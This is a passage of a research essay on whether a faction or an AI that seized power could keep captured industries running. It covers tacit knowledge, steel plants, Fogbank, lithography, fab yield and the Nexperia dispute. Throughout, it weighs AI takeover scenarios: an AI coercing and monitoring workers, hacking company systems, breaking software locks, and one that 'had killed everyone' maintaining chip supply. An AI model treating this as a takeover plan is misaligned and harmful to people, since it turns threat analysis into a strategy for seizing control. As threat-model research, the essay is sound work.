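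In 1944 the Office of Strategic Services, the forerunner of the CIA, produced the *Simple Sabotage Field Manual* for ordinary people in enemy territory. It advised workers to work slowly, pretend not to understand instructions, and do poor work and blame the tools. It also told them never to pass on their skill and experience to a less skilled worker. Each of these acts looks like ordinary incompetence or bad luck. The manual is evidence of what the agency thought would be hard to detect, but not of how many people followed the advice.

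Germany had trouble detecting sabotage even where it used extreme violence. Concentration camp prisoners assembled V-2 missiles in tunnels near Nordhausen, and the SS hanged many whom it suspected of sabotage. Many of the missiles failed, but the V-2 was also a new and complicated weapon that Germany had rushed into production. If a missile broke up in flight, the cause might have been a deliberately bad weld, a starving prisoner's mistake, or a design fault.

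The Rosatom men who first watched the crews at Zaporizhzhia were better placed, because they ran similar reactors at home and recognised much of what they saw. Even so, Novaya Gazeta Europe reports that Ruslan Lavryk, an engineer who refused to sign a Rosatom contract, spent his time at the plant sabotaging Rosatom's work, mainly the equipment it had brought in for live broadcasts on Russian state television. He later left under threat, and in 2025 a Russian court jailed him for 16 years for treason, over donations to the Ukrainian army and information about Russian troops. The article mentions no damage to the reactors. Workers who live beside a reactor have good reason not to harm it, but someone in a chip plant could spoil a batch of wafers without endangering anyone.

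AI could make monitoring much cheaper. A system that watched every worker through cameras and compared each repair with thousands of others might notice differences that a human guard would miss. It could watch even more closely if, as Cotra expects, AI eventually needs only a small number of coerced people. But the system would still need examples of good work on the same kind of machine, and there would be few for rare repairs. It would also be hard to prove that a worker had kept quiet about a fault. If a mechanic heard a bearing starting to fail and said nothing, the recording would show only that he walked past the machine, not that he noticed the problem.

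## Machines and blueprints without the people who know them

A seizer whose experts have all fled or died cannot rehire or threaten them. The seizer has only the machines, and perhaps the drawings and manuals, as in Lee's story of the vanished chip workers. Steelmakers, physicists, aircraft designers and weapons laboratories have all had to work out the missing knowledge for themselves, with very mixed results. The most informative case comes from China, where a quarrel between two governments produced something close to an experiment.

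### Chinese steel plants after 1960

In the 1950s the Soviet Union agreed to help China build the 156 Projects, a set of industrial complexes that would duplicate Soviet factories. The Soviets planned to send each plant modern machinery, blueprints, and experts who would spend about three years training its engineers, supervisors and technicians. Deliveries ran late, so the steel plants opened with old Chinese equipment while waiting for the Soviet machines. In July 1960, as the alliance collapsed, the Soviet Union suddenly recalled its experts and stopped sending machines.

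*Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development* (Giorcelli and Li, 2026) follows the programme's 304 steel plants for four decades. When the experts left, 98 of the plants had received both machines and training, 91 only the machines, and 115 neither.

The comparison is informative because officials had little chance to steer the most help to the best plants. Plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan, for example, were all supposed to copy the same works in Volgograd. The Soviet Union shipped blast furnaces to the first two in 1957, but then a fire ruined the one meant for Taiyuan. The Soviet experts were late because they had to learn to use the new furnaces themselves and their translators were slow to learn Chinese. They had trained only the staff at Baotou when Moscow called them home. Each machine and each expert suited one design, so China could not easily send them to a more promising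 plant. Giorcelli and Li also found that, before any help arrived, the three groups of plants had made similar amounts of steel, of similar quality, with similar workforces, and that their output had moved in parallel for five years.

For the first two years, the plants that received only machines made no more steel than the plants that received neither machines nor training, probably because their workers were still learning to use them. By the seventh year they were making 12% more, but this advantage then shrank and was gone after 20 years. The plants that received both machines and training made 7.9% more steel than the machine-only plants after two years. They made 19.1% more after 20 years and 48.7% more after 40, with about the same number of workers and the same amounts of coke and iron.

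Some of the difference came from daily practice. Soviet experts had taught a way of sampling molten metal that cut the time needed to find its composition from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while making it. Trained plants also did more preventive maintenance and lost fewer hours to unexpected stoppages. At Tangshan, which had the furnace but no training, a visitor in the early 1960s found workers copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of their output.

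The rest came from upgrading. In the 1960s steelmakers elsewhere were adopting the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon, and by the end of the decade continuous casting had made much of the Soviet equipment obsolete. Trained plants were far more likely to adopt both processes, while machine-only plants were no more likely to do so than plants that had received no Soviet machines. Lack of money probably doesn't explain the difference, since all three groups kept a similar share of their profits to spend on improvements.

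The machine-only plants did keep running, however, and all 304 plants were still open in 2000. That alone proves little, because the Chinese state hardly ever closed a factory before the 1990s, but the machine-only plants also went on making about as much steel as the plants with neither machines nor training. Workers with new machines and no teachers could evidently learn to run them fairly well within a few years, but they could not keep up with a changing industry. Tangshan might have satisfied a seizer who wanted steel for the next ten years, but it would not have satisfied one who wanted a growing industrial base.

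The study measures the effect of training, which is not the same as tacit knowledge. The Soviet experts taught mathematics, physics, chemistry, planning and statistics, all of which anyone can find in a textbook. In 1957 fewer than 35% of the technical staff in Chinese factories had studied beyond technical middle school. A modern engineer, or an AI that had read the textbooks, would start with much of what the machine-only plants lacked. The experts also took their technical materials with them when they left, so those plants may have been short of documents as well as teachers. But the plants' workers already made steel for a living, an advantage that a seizer's recruits might lack.

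Thirty years earlier, the Soviet Union had been importing skilled people. During its First Five-Year Plan it recruited North Americans to work in Karelia, a forested region on the Finnish border. *The Effect of Western Technology on Soviet Industrial Development* combines records of more than 5,000 of these specialists with the accounts of every Soviet enterprise in Karelia and the neighbouring Northern Region, and finds large and lasting productivity gains in wood processing. The specialists came as part of a wider transfer of Western technology, so the effect of their knowledge is harder to separate from that of their equipment than it is in the Chinese case. But the gains depended on the education and skill of the local workers and on the absence of a language barrier, which suggests that the knowledge mattered, because workers need a shared language to learn from a foreman but not to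 use a saw. Many of the recruits were of Finnish descent, and many people in the region spoke Finnish.

### Lasers and nuclear weapons

In the early 1970s, many physicists in British laboratories could not build a fairly simple laser from a published description, so poor schooling can't explain every failure to learn from documents.

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that works at ordinary atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the laser in 1970, and descriptions of it soon appeared in print. Collins found no laboratory that had built a working one from written sources alone. Every team that succeeded had been in personal contact with somebody who already had a working laser, and some teams failed even with that contact.

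In later work he traced one cause of failure to the length of a wire. The laser needs a very rapid discharge of electricity, and if the wire from the capacitors to the electrode is too long, the discharge is too slow. Early builders didn't know that the length mattered, and a circuit diagram does not show it. People who had seen a working laser tended to copy its short wire anyway. A machine can therefore contain a solution that none of its users could explain. This helps someone who seizes a plant, because they can examine the plant itself and not just a diagram.

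Collins's result is also limited because he showed only that personal contact was by far the quickest way to learn. His physicists were in a hurry and could telephone a colleague or visit another laboratory, so they had little reason to spend two more years working alone. A team with no one to call might eventually have succeeded by varying one thing at a time.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the same idea to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who said that computer models never settled whether a new design would work. Designers also relied on judgement formed over years of working beside older colleagues and comparing predictions with test results. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if a country stopped testing and stopped training successors,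 this judgement could die with the people who had it, even though the reports remained in the archive. Nuclear weapons would then be partly uninvented, and a later government could invent them again only by repeating much of the work.

Some researchers cite the early nuclear powers as evidence that documents leave out much of the knowledge needed to build a bomb. The United States took about three years to make its first. The Soviet Union knew that a bomb could be built and had detailed reports from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American project and spied for Moscow, yet it needed four years after launching its full-scale effort in August 1945. Britain had sent scientists to work at Los Alamos, the main American laboratory, but took more than five years after its government decided to go ahead in 1947. If the documents had contained nearly everything, the later projects should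 have been much faster than the first. However, both countries also had to build an industry to produce the nuclear material, which took up much of the time and would have done so even if they had had all the Los Alamos designers.

The United States later lost and recovered the knowledge of how to make a secret material code-named Fogbank, which American factories had produced for certain warheads until 1989. In 2000 the government began a programme to refurbish those warheads and needed more Fogbank. According to a 2009 GAO report, the responsible agency had kept few records of how to make it, and almost everyone who had made it had retired or left. The plant had to build a new facility and work out the process again, and did not produce usable material until 2008.

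Even the old staff could not have told the newcomers everything. According to an article from Los Alamos, the first new batches failed because modern workers purified an ingredient more thoroughly than their predecessors had, which removed an impurity that turned out to be essential. Nobody had noticed the impurity in the 1980s, or needed to, because the original process worked.

As long as a seized process stays exactly as the staff left it, it keeps whatever unknown features make it work, like the laser's short wire. The seizer runs into trouble when the process has to change, for instance because a supplier has stopped delivering one chemical and the replacement is slightly purer.

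### A bomber and its engines

The most famous success also relied on exact copying. In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union kept them, and in 1945 Joseph Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the aircraft as closely as possible. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, about two years after the order, and Soviet factories built more than 800.

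Tupolev's engineers copied the B-29 without blueprints or help from Boeing, which designed it. But they had a large Soviet aircraft industry behind them, which had just spent four years building warplanes by the thousand, and they knew enough to adapt parts that did not suit Soviet factories. For example, American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch and Soviet sheet in millimetres, so the engineers had to decide for each panel whether to accept extra weight or lose some strength. They used Soviet engines descended from an American design that the Soviet Union had built under licence in the 1930s.

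The Tu-4 shows how much an experienced team can learn from a machine alone. The Tangshan steelworkers also had a modern machine and tried to copy what its makers did, but they had much less experience to fill the gaps with. Polanyi's point that instructions depend on the learner's own effort seems to apply to learning from machines too.

Chinese engineers struggled far more with jet engines for fighters. They began developing the WS-10 in the 1980s and could examine Russian engines, which China bought in large numbers. Yet early WS-10s were unreliable, and China's most advanced fighter, the J-20, first flew with Russian engines. China first displayed J-20s with Chinese engines at an air show in Zhuhai in 2021, more than 30 years after work on the WS-10 began.

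Engineers can't work out how to make a turbine blade just by examining a finished one. They can cut it open, measure it and analyse the alloy, but they can't see how fast the maker cooled the metal in the mould, or how many blades it threw away before it found a method that worked nearly every time. They have to repeat those trials, and a fault may appear only after hundreds of hours of flight.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli used cases like this in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) to argue that stolen drawings and captured examples help a country copy its rivals' weapons less than they used to. Scholars had often assumed that a rising power could save itself the cost of invention by copying. Gilli and Gilli accepted that this had once worked. Before the First World War, Germany was soon building battleships to match the Dreadnought, the new British ship that had made every older battleship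 obsolete. But weapons have since become vastly more complex. Each part now has to perform close to its physical limits without disturbing the others, and the knowledge of how to achieve this is spread through organisations that have been solving such problems for decades.

The Tu-4 fits this account, since a 1940s bomber is far simpler than a stealth fighter, and so does the WS-10's long delay. The account is less helpful for predicting how long copying should take, because almost any delay is consistent with copying being harder than before. China eventually made its engine, but it had a large budget and did not face the kind of deadline a seizer would.

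### China's lithography machines

China is now trying to copy lithography machines, which are more complex than jet engines, and this time it has some of the people who made the originals. These machines project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML is still the only company that sells them. Export controls have kept China from buying any since 2019. But it owns many machines of an older type, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which use a layer of water to help focus the light.

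In December 2025 Reuters revealed that China had built a prototype EUV machine. According to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025), former ASML engineers built it, working under false names and using parts from older ASML machines. One of them was reportedly Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light source technology. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, a source told Reuters that the prototype would not have been possible without such people. About 100 recent graduates were also taking components apart and reassembling them, and those who succeeded received bonuses. The prototype, finished in early 2025, could generate EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government was aiming for chips by 2028, although TrendForce (2025) noted that 2030 was thought more realistic.

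One anonymous source is weak evidence for how much the engineers contributed. But the project took the trouble to hire people under false names, which suggests they had knowledge that wasn't available in a manual.

In *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and two co-authors (2026) extend the pair's earlier argument to chipmaking machines. They were responding to an American suspicion, which ASML denies, that one of its EUV machines had reached China. They accept that a complete machine would help Chinese engineers understand its components, but argue that it would not show them how to make the components work together. A laser strikes about 50,000 droplets of tin every second to produce the light. The heat and vibration must not disturb mirrors and moving parts that have to stay in position to within less than the width of an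 atom for months. ASML learned to manage this through decades of testing and failure, alongside roughly 5,000 suppliers. No single engineer knows how to do all of it, so hiring a few dozen would provide only part of the knowledge.

Owning the machine also doesn't give anyone the skill to maintain it. ASML trains its support engineers for nearly a year before they may work on one unsupervised. One engineer caught a fault early by feeling a barely perceptible distortion in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the whole machine would have stopped.

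China's record with the older DUV machines gives some idea of how quickly it is learning. In July 2026 a Reuters source said that Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company, had begun mass production of Chinese immersion DUV machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*. The source added that the machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. Gilli and colleagues reject the phrase "mass production" for five machines that are still in development, and James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, compares those five with ASML's roughly 130 a year. But these are real machines due to go to chipmakers, the technology dates only from the 2000s, and China previously could not make such machines.

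The Financial Times reported that the leading Chinese DUV machine uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) also describes Huawei's role in bringing together the many firms involved. Huawei invests in the equipment makers and helps to get their machines into Chinese fabs, which had been reluctant to risk their wafers on untested domestic tools. The toolmakers needed those trials to find out what was wrong with their machines, so persuading a customer to try them was part of the relearning.

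EUV is much further off. In October 2026 Richard Yu, the head of Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV machines (WinFuture, *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie*, 2026). The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled an EUV light source with a claimed 90% of its parts made in China. The source produces 15 watts (Li, *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, 2026), whereas ASML needed about 250 before its machines were fast enough for mass production. Langdao Silex expects to sell the source within three to five years. Experts quoted in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, pointed out that China had announced a less advanced lithography machine a few years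 earlier and that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

Low, Turner and Dean (2026) give the most careful public forecast in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, a joint project of the AI Futures Project and The Substrate. They estimate when Chinese machines will be making advanced chips in commercial quantities, a much stricter test than producing light or a few working chips. They start by assuming that China will need about as long as the pioneers did, and apply this assumption in two ways.

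One way to estimate when China could make commercial 5-nanometre chips with its own EUV machines is to use the time the whole industry took. Serious work on EUV began in 1997, and the first commercial 5-nanometre chips made with it appeared 23 years later, in 2020. If China began in earnest between 2015 and 2021, the same pace would have it finish between 2038 and 2044. The other way is to match China's latest machine to an old one of ASML's. They judge the 2025 prototype to be roughly equal to ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 or 2008, which came 14 and 12 years before commercial 5-nanometre production. The same gap would put China's production in 2039 or 2037.

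| Basis of the forecast | Immersion DUV, for 7-nanometre chips | EUV, for 5-nanometre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time the whole industry took | 2032 to 2038 | 2038 to 2044 |
| Time ASML took from a comparable machine | 2033 to 2036 | 2037 to 2039 |

Both methods rest on one company's history, and a copier might well be faster than an inventor. ASML spent years on a light source that used xenon before it changed to tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that. The AI Futures Project also lists stolen trade secrets, heavy state funding and better AI as reasons China might beat these dates. AI could already help with the millions of lines of code in an EUV machine, and later systems might replace some physical trials with simulation, although much of the work would still have to wait for experiments. But China's suppliers are less experienced than ASML's were, and one lagging component can delay the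 whole machine. Dylan Patel, a chip industry analyst, is more optimistic, and predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and pre-commercial EUV machines by 2030. The two forecasts are compatible, at least for EUV, because ASML's EUV machines were in some sense pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

If commercial production does begin around the late 2030s, a country with a vast budget, some of the original engineers and parts of the original machines will have needed well over a decade to get there from a prototype. That supports Lee's guess that restarting the chip industry without its workers could take decades, but only for the part of the industry that makes the machines, and in Lee's story the machines are still there.

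### Judging from famous failures

Fogbank comes up in nearly every discussion of lost knowledge because its loss was so surprising. Factories that resume an old product without much difficulty seldom make the news, and sociologists don't study them. But governments hide their failures, and a state that spent ten years failing to copy an engine has no reason to announce it. Nobody can therefore estimate from a few well-known cases how often people succeed in rebuilding lost knowledge.

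Most of the well-known copiers eventually succeeded. Tupolev had a flying bomber in two years, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in four, the American government could make Fogbank again after about eight, and China put its own engines in its fighters after more than 30. These cases are evidence against the view that tacit knowledge makes a technology impossible to recover. For a seizer, though, the length of the delay matters more than eventual success, and it varies widely. If AI Impacts is right that GPUs last five to seven years, an AI could survive a two-year delay in relearning how to make an essential material, but it might not survive an eight-year delay unless it could stretch its supply of chips.

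Copiers also attempt something harder than many seizers do. China has to build an EUV machine from nothing, whereas a seizer who captures a working fab already has several and needs to operate and repair them. The machine-only steel plants are closer to the seizer's situation, and within seven years they were outproducing plants with older equipment. But a steelworks that makes flawed steel is still of some use, while a fab with a similar error rate might produce almost no working chips.

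The copiers often lacked suppliers as well as know-how, so their delays overstate how much of the obstacle is tacit knowledge. Giorcelli and Li could separate the two effects because the plants they studied had the same machines and similar inputs, with or without the training. Nobody can do that for lithography, because even if every ASML engineer moved to Shanghai, they would still need mirrors that Zeiss makes only for ASML. The distinction is of little help to a seizer who has lost both the engineers and the suppliers, because Zeiss's mirror makers have tacit knowledge too.

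## Chip fabs: yield and dependence on outside suppliers

A seizer who captures a working fab has to keep it making chips that work, which takes more than keeping it running. A fab can have electricity, a full shift of workers and every machine in use, and still produce almost no usable chips.

### What fab staff do

A fab makes chips on wafers, silicon discs usually 30 centimetres across. One machine covers the wafer with a thin film. Another adds photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it. A chemical developer washes away part of the photoresist, and an etching machine cuts the pattern into the film underneath. Other machines clean the wafer and measure the result. The fab repeats this cycle, with variations, for dozens of layers, so an advanced chip needs hundreds of steps and takes about three months.

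Machines already do nearly all the routine work in a modern fab. Carriers on ceiling rails take sealed boxes of wafers from one machine to the next, and software sets the order. Each machine follows a recipe, a stored list of settings such as temperature and gas flow. Fabs used to depend far more on manual work. *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (Lécuyer, 2019), a history of manufacturing at Intel, describes labour-intensive plants in the 1970s whose equipment ran only about a fifth of the time because of breakdowns and poor scheduling.

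Most of the people who remain deal with things that go wrong. TSMC's *Yield Excellence Engineer*, a job advertisement for its Arizona site, asks for someone to find the sources of defects, run experiments and use statistical process control, which means tracking each machine's measurements and correcting any drift before it ruins many wafers. Technicians also replace worn parts and then have to retune the machine until it gives the same results as before.

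Tracing a defect to its cause can be very hard. If chips near the edge of a wafer fail their tests, the cause may be a step from weeks earlier, and that step may do harm only in combination with another. Engineers check which machines the bad wafers went through, examine the defects under a microscope, make a guess and test it on new wafers with one thing changed. As Intel's chips became finer, its engineers discovered that air pressure and the temperature of the rinsing water affected the results. In one case the length of a cooling hose, which nobody would think to write down until it caused trouble, had a catastrophic effect.

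Even a fab's own staff can lose control of it. Lécuyer describes "yield crashes" in Silicon Valley in the 1970s, when a fab suddenly stopped producing any saleable chips and its staff needed weeks to recover, even though all the experts were still there.

### A simple model of yield

Yield is the share of the chips on a wafer that work. The simplest model of it assumes that defects land on the wafer at random, like raindrops, and that a single defect ruins a chip. If a chip has an area of A square centimetres, and each square centimetre has D defects on average, then the average chip has A × D defects. The chance that a chip has none, which is also the yield, is

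Y = exp(−A·D)

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The table applies this to an 8 cm² chip, about the size of an H100, and to two smaller ones.

| Chip area | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² | 1 defect per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm² | 45% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 1 cm² | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.1 cm² | 99% | 95% | 90% |

About 65 whole chips of 8 cm² fit on a wafer, so a fab that processed 10,000 wafers a month would make about 290,000 working chips a month at the lowest defect density and about 220 at the highest. The fab would look the same to a visitor in both cases, with the same machines running and the same number of wafers coming out.

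The defects from all the steps add up, so one bad step can ruin the yield. If a process had 500 steps and each added 0.0002 defects per square centimetre, the total would be 0.1 and the yield 45%. If just one of those steps then went wrong and added 0.4, the yield would fall to 2%. A seizer could therefore lose almost all of the output despite keeping nearly all of the staff, at least until someone found the bad step.

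The model underestimates yield for at least two reasons. Real defects tend to cluster, so several may hit the same chip and leave its neighbours intact. A common correction is Y = (1 + A·D/α)^(−α), where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the yield of the 8 cm² chip is 11% at 0.5 defects per cm² and 4% at 1 defect per cm². Designers also build in spare circuits. The H100 has 144 processing blocks, but Nvidia sells it with at most 132 of them switched on, so a defect in one block need not ruin the chip.

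However, the model leaves out faults that don't occur at random. A film that is slightly too thick can ruin every chip on the wafer. Other chips work but run too slowly, or pass their tests and fail a few months later.

A seizer could also accept a low yield. According to Lécuyer, Intel's yields in the 1970s were often only 10% to 20%, yet its annual sales rose about two-hundredfold over the decade because nobody else could make the same chips. But a fab with a 2% yield needs more than 20 times as many wafers for each working chip as one with a 45% yield, and it uses up chemicals and spare parts correspondingly fast. A seizer who can't buy more supplies would therefore run out sooner.

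Smaller chips would help more. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, working chips would cover 61% of a wafer of 1 cm² chips, compared with 2% of a wafer of the large ones. But the seizer would have to connect many small chips to do the work of one large chip, and the connected chips would be slower and less efficient. It would also need someone who knew how to make a new design and a new set of masks, the plates that carry the pattern for each layer.

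### Copying a fab exactly

Intel found it difficult to move a process to a new fab, even though the new staff had the recipes, similar machines and help from the original engineers. When its chips had features about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, staff at its second and third fabs changed the equipment and the process to suit themselves, and in effect each fab had to learn everything again. In the next generation, a reliability problem delayed a new fab by three months, and matching the original fab's yields took about a year.

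Intel changed its approach after Japanese competitors nearly ruined it in the mid-1980s. Lécuyer reports that Japanese yields averaged about 75% in 1986, 15 percentage points above American yields for similar chips. Intel's sales office in Tokyo had warned managers, but the head of component production later admitted that nobody, including him, had believed the reports. Intel engineers then visited Japanese plants and found yields of around 90%. A seizer with only one fab and no competitors to compare it with might not realise how low its yields were.

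Intel developed a method called "copy exactly" under Craig Barrett, its new head of manufacturing. Engineers reproduce in a second fab everything in the original that might affect the process, down to the diameter of each pipe and the number of bends in it. They then compare the two fabs' measurements, starting with the gases and power that enter each machine and ending with the finished chips. If something doesn't match, they must find the cause rather than compensate by adjusting another setting, because the adjustment could upset something nobody is measuring.

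In Tom's Hardware's *Intel's 65 nm yields already at 90 nm level*, Steven Megli, an Intel plant manager in Arizona, said his staff had spent weeks giving their fab the same air quality as the one in Oregon, since a difference in humidity alone could change the yield. Engineers once needed only a week to trace a subtle fault in a chip's metal wiring to a typing error in a recipe, because so little else differed between the fabs. New Intel fabs began to match the original yield from their first wafers. *Manufacturing Capital*, in Intel's 2020 annual report, still describes the company as transferring each process identically from a central development fab.

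An engineer who copies every bend in a pipe doesn't need to know which bend matters, like the physicists who copied a laser's short wire. Exact copying also leaves a very detailed record of how the fab should be set up, which an AI could read. This is good evidence that chipmaking knowledge doesn't exist only in engineers' minds. But Intel's engineers had a working fab to compare the new one with, and colleagues there who could answer questions. Someone who seized one fab would start with a perfect copy of the old staff's work, but would then have to notice and correct every change without another working fab for comparison. Seizing several matched fabs would make this easier, because comparing a faulty fab with the working ones would help to find the problem.

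### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC, the main manufacturer of advanced AI chips, recently moved a production process to a country where few people knew how to run it. It announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 but couldn't find enough skilled people to install the equipment, and it delayed full production from 2024 to 2025. Once the fab was making chips, its yield was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan, according to Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass Taiwan* (2024).

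TSMC did this by sending more than 1,000 Taiwanese engineers to Arizona on three-year contracts, which were nearing their end in May 2026, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Flags Four Key Challenges in Arizona Buildout* (2026). TSMC had a large pool to draw on, since close to 90% of its more than 83,000 employees are Taiwanese, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC Overseas Fabs*. The fab has also made a profit, after about $1.25 billion of operating losses over four years, and a profit would be hard to make with poor yields.

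In the Asterisk debate, Lee suggested that the difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge to America might be the main obstacle to making more chips there. Arizona's yield shows that TSMC can overcome this obstacle in a few years with enough teachers, but it is still unclear whether the local staff could manage alone. A better test will come when the Taiwanese engineers go home, though TrendForce notes that TSMC may try to extend some of their postings. If yield holds steady after they leave, that would suggest that relearning takes about three years with expert help, which a seizer whose experts had fled would not have.

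The transfer also increases what a faction could capture inside the United States. As more engineers learn the work in Arizona and more suppliers move there, the faction would need less from abroad. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab on 4 December 2026 and plans to make 3-nanometre chips in volume at its second from the second half of 2027, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). It also hopes that its Taiwanese suppliers of chemicals and equipment will follow, according to Newswav's *TSMC Arizona project yields profit amid water and labour challenges*.

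### Dependence on other firms

Even a complete and willing staff could not run a fab for long without outside help. In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that nobody could control the company by force, because an invasion would leave its factories unable to operate. He said the factories depended on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and fault diagnosis.

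Liu had an interest in saying so, because China's leaders would have one less reason to invade Taiwan if they believed him. But the dependencies he listed are real, and they would fail at different speeds.

The lithography machines need regular service and parts from ASML. Without them, a fab might keep running for weeks or months on its stock of parts. A remote shutdown would stop it much faster. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded.

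A fab's chemicals run out, and photoresist spoils after some months even if unused. Any substitute has to be extremely pure and consistent. In early 2019 TSMC received a batch of photoresist containing an ingredient that the supplier had treated abnormally. TSMC had to scrap a large number of wafers and expected to lose about $550 million of revenue that quarter. This happened even though it had its full staff and an established supplier. Anyone who seized a fab and bought photoresist from a chemical works that had never made it before should expect many such batches.

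Software may be the easiest dependency for an AI to overcome. The AI might break a licence lock, or write a replacement for a program that analyses faults. Rewriting the control software of a lithography machine would be riskier, because a mistake could damage a machine that whoever seized the fab can't replace.

Liu was describing an invader cut off by its suppliers. A faction that controlled a recognised government might keep its suppliers, but an AI that had killed everyone would need to learn the work of the chemical firms and toolmakers as well as that of the fab.

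### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia makes simple chips, such as transistors and diodes, for cars and consumer electronics. Since 2025 its Dutch headquarters has had no control over the company's largest plant, despite the backing of a government and a court.

Nexperia has its head office in Nijmegen, but the Chinese firm Wingtech bought it between 2018 and 2020. Before the dispute, Nexperia made wafers in Germany and Britain and sent most of them to China, where workers cut out, tested and packaged the chips. According to Wingtech's chair, cited by S&P Global (2025), about 80% of the capacity for finished products was in mainland China, and 70% at a single plant in Dongguan.

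On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government invoked a law that let a minister block or reverse Nexperia's decisions. It cited serious failures of governance, which it said put important European technical knowledge at risk (*Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). A week later a court in Amsterdam suspended Nexperia's chief executive, who also controlled Wingtech, and gave an independent administrator control of Wingtech's voting rights. China restricted exports of Nexperia's finished chips.

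The Chinese unit then told its employees to follow only local managers and reject instructions from abroad, Caixin reported that October in *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025). In Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), headquarters complained that the unit was refusing to pay for wafers, had taken the company seals and was telling customers to pay into unauthorised bank accounts. By late November, headquarters had resorted to an open letter because its calls and emails had brought no meaningful response. Nexperia (2025) wrote in it that customers were reporting imminent stoppages.

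Headquarters did have some power over Dongguan. Ma (2026) reports in *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, that headquarters halted wafer supplies on 26 October and that the Chinese unit also lost its computer systems and its access to headquarters' data. Headquarters disputes part of this, saying it supplied wafers throughout October and Dongguan should have had several months' stock. Whatever headquarters cut off, it didn't make the Chinese managers obey. An AI that had hacked a company's central systems could face the same problem at any plant whose staff were willing to disconnect from those systems.

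The Dongguan plant needed a new source of wafers, so the unit began looking for Chinese suppliers in late 2025. By July and August 2026 it had reached risk production, an early stage at which some problems may remain, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Ma reports the unit's claim that it delivered more than 40 billion chips in 11 months with no quality incidents. If the whole company used to ship about 110 billion chips a year, and 80% came from China, the Chinese plants would normally have delivered about 80 billion in that time, so even by the unit's own count they were running at roughly half their old rate.

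The Dutch side had to replace the testing and packaging it had lost. By October 2026 it had installed capacity for about 55 billion chips a year in Malaysia and the Philippines, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). That is about half of what the company used to ship. CFi.CN's *Nexperia CEO称与中国业务复合仍有希望* (2026) reported in November that production still fell short of demand.

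The Dutch minister suspended his order in November 2025, but the court's measures remained. A year later the same court ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw a Chinese lawsuit, with penalties of up to €300 million. Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026) also reports that a court in Dongguan had frozen some of Nexperia's assets. Nexperia's headquarters is seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). Nexperia's interim chief executive says the two halves of the company could still reunite (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026), but headquarters has removed the Chinese units from its accounts, citing a "loss of actual control" (Nexperia, 2026).

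The Dutch government never tried to take over the Dongguan plant physically, and the staff there had their own government's support. The case shows how little a court order or a password may achieve in another country, but not whether those workers would have resisted soldiers. Missing knowledge was not the main reason for the split, but it mattered more afterwards, when each half had to replace the other's part of the work. Both made a lot of progress within about a year, but they were making simple products and could buy machines and hire partners freely.

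### Older chips and existing chips

Nexperia's experience suggests that the most advanced fabs are atypical. Older, simpler chips are easier to make, and far more people know how to make them. In the yield model, a fab with one defect per square centimetre makes almost no working 8 cm² chips, but 90% of its 0.1 cm² chips work. Older designs also have larger features, so a speck of dust that would ruin an advanced chip may not harm an older one. A faction could meet much of its need for chips in power stations, vehicles and telephones with these older designs.

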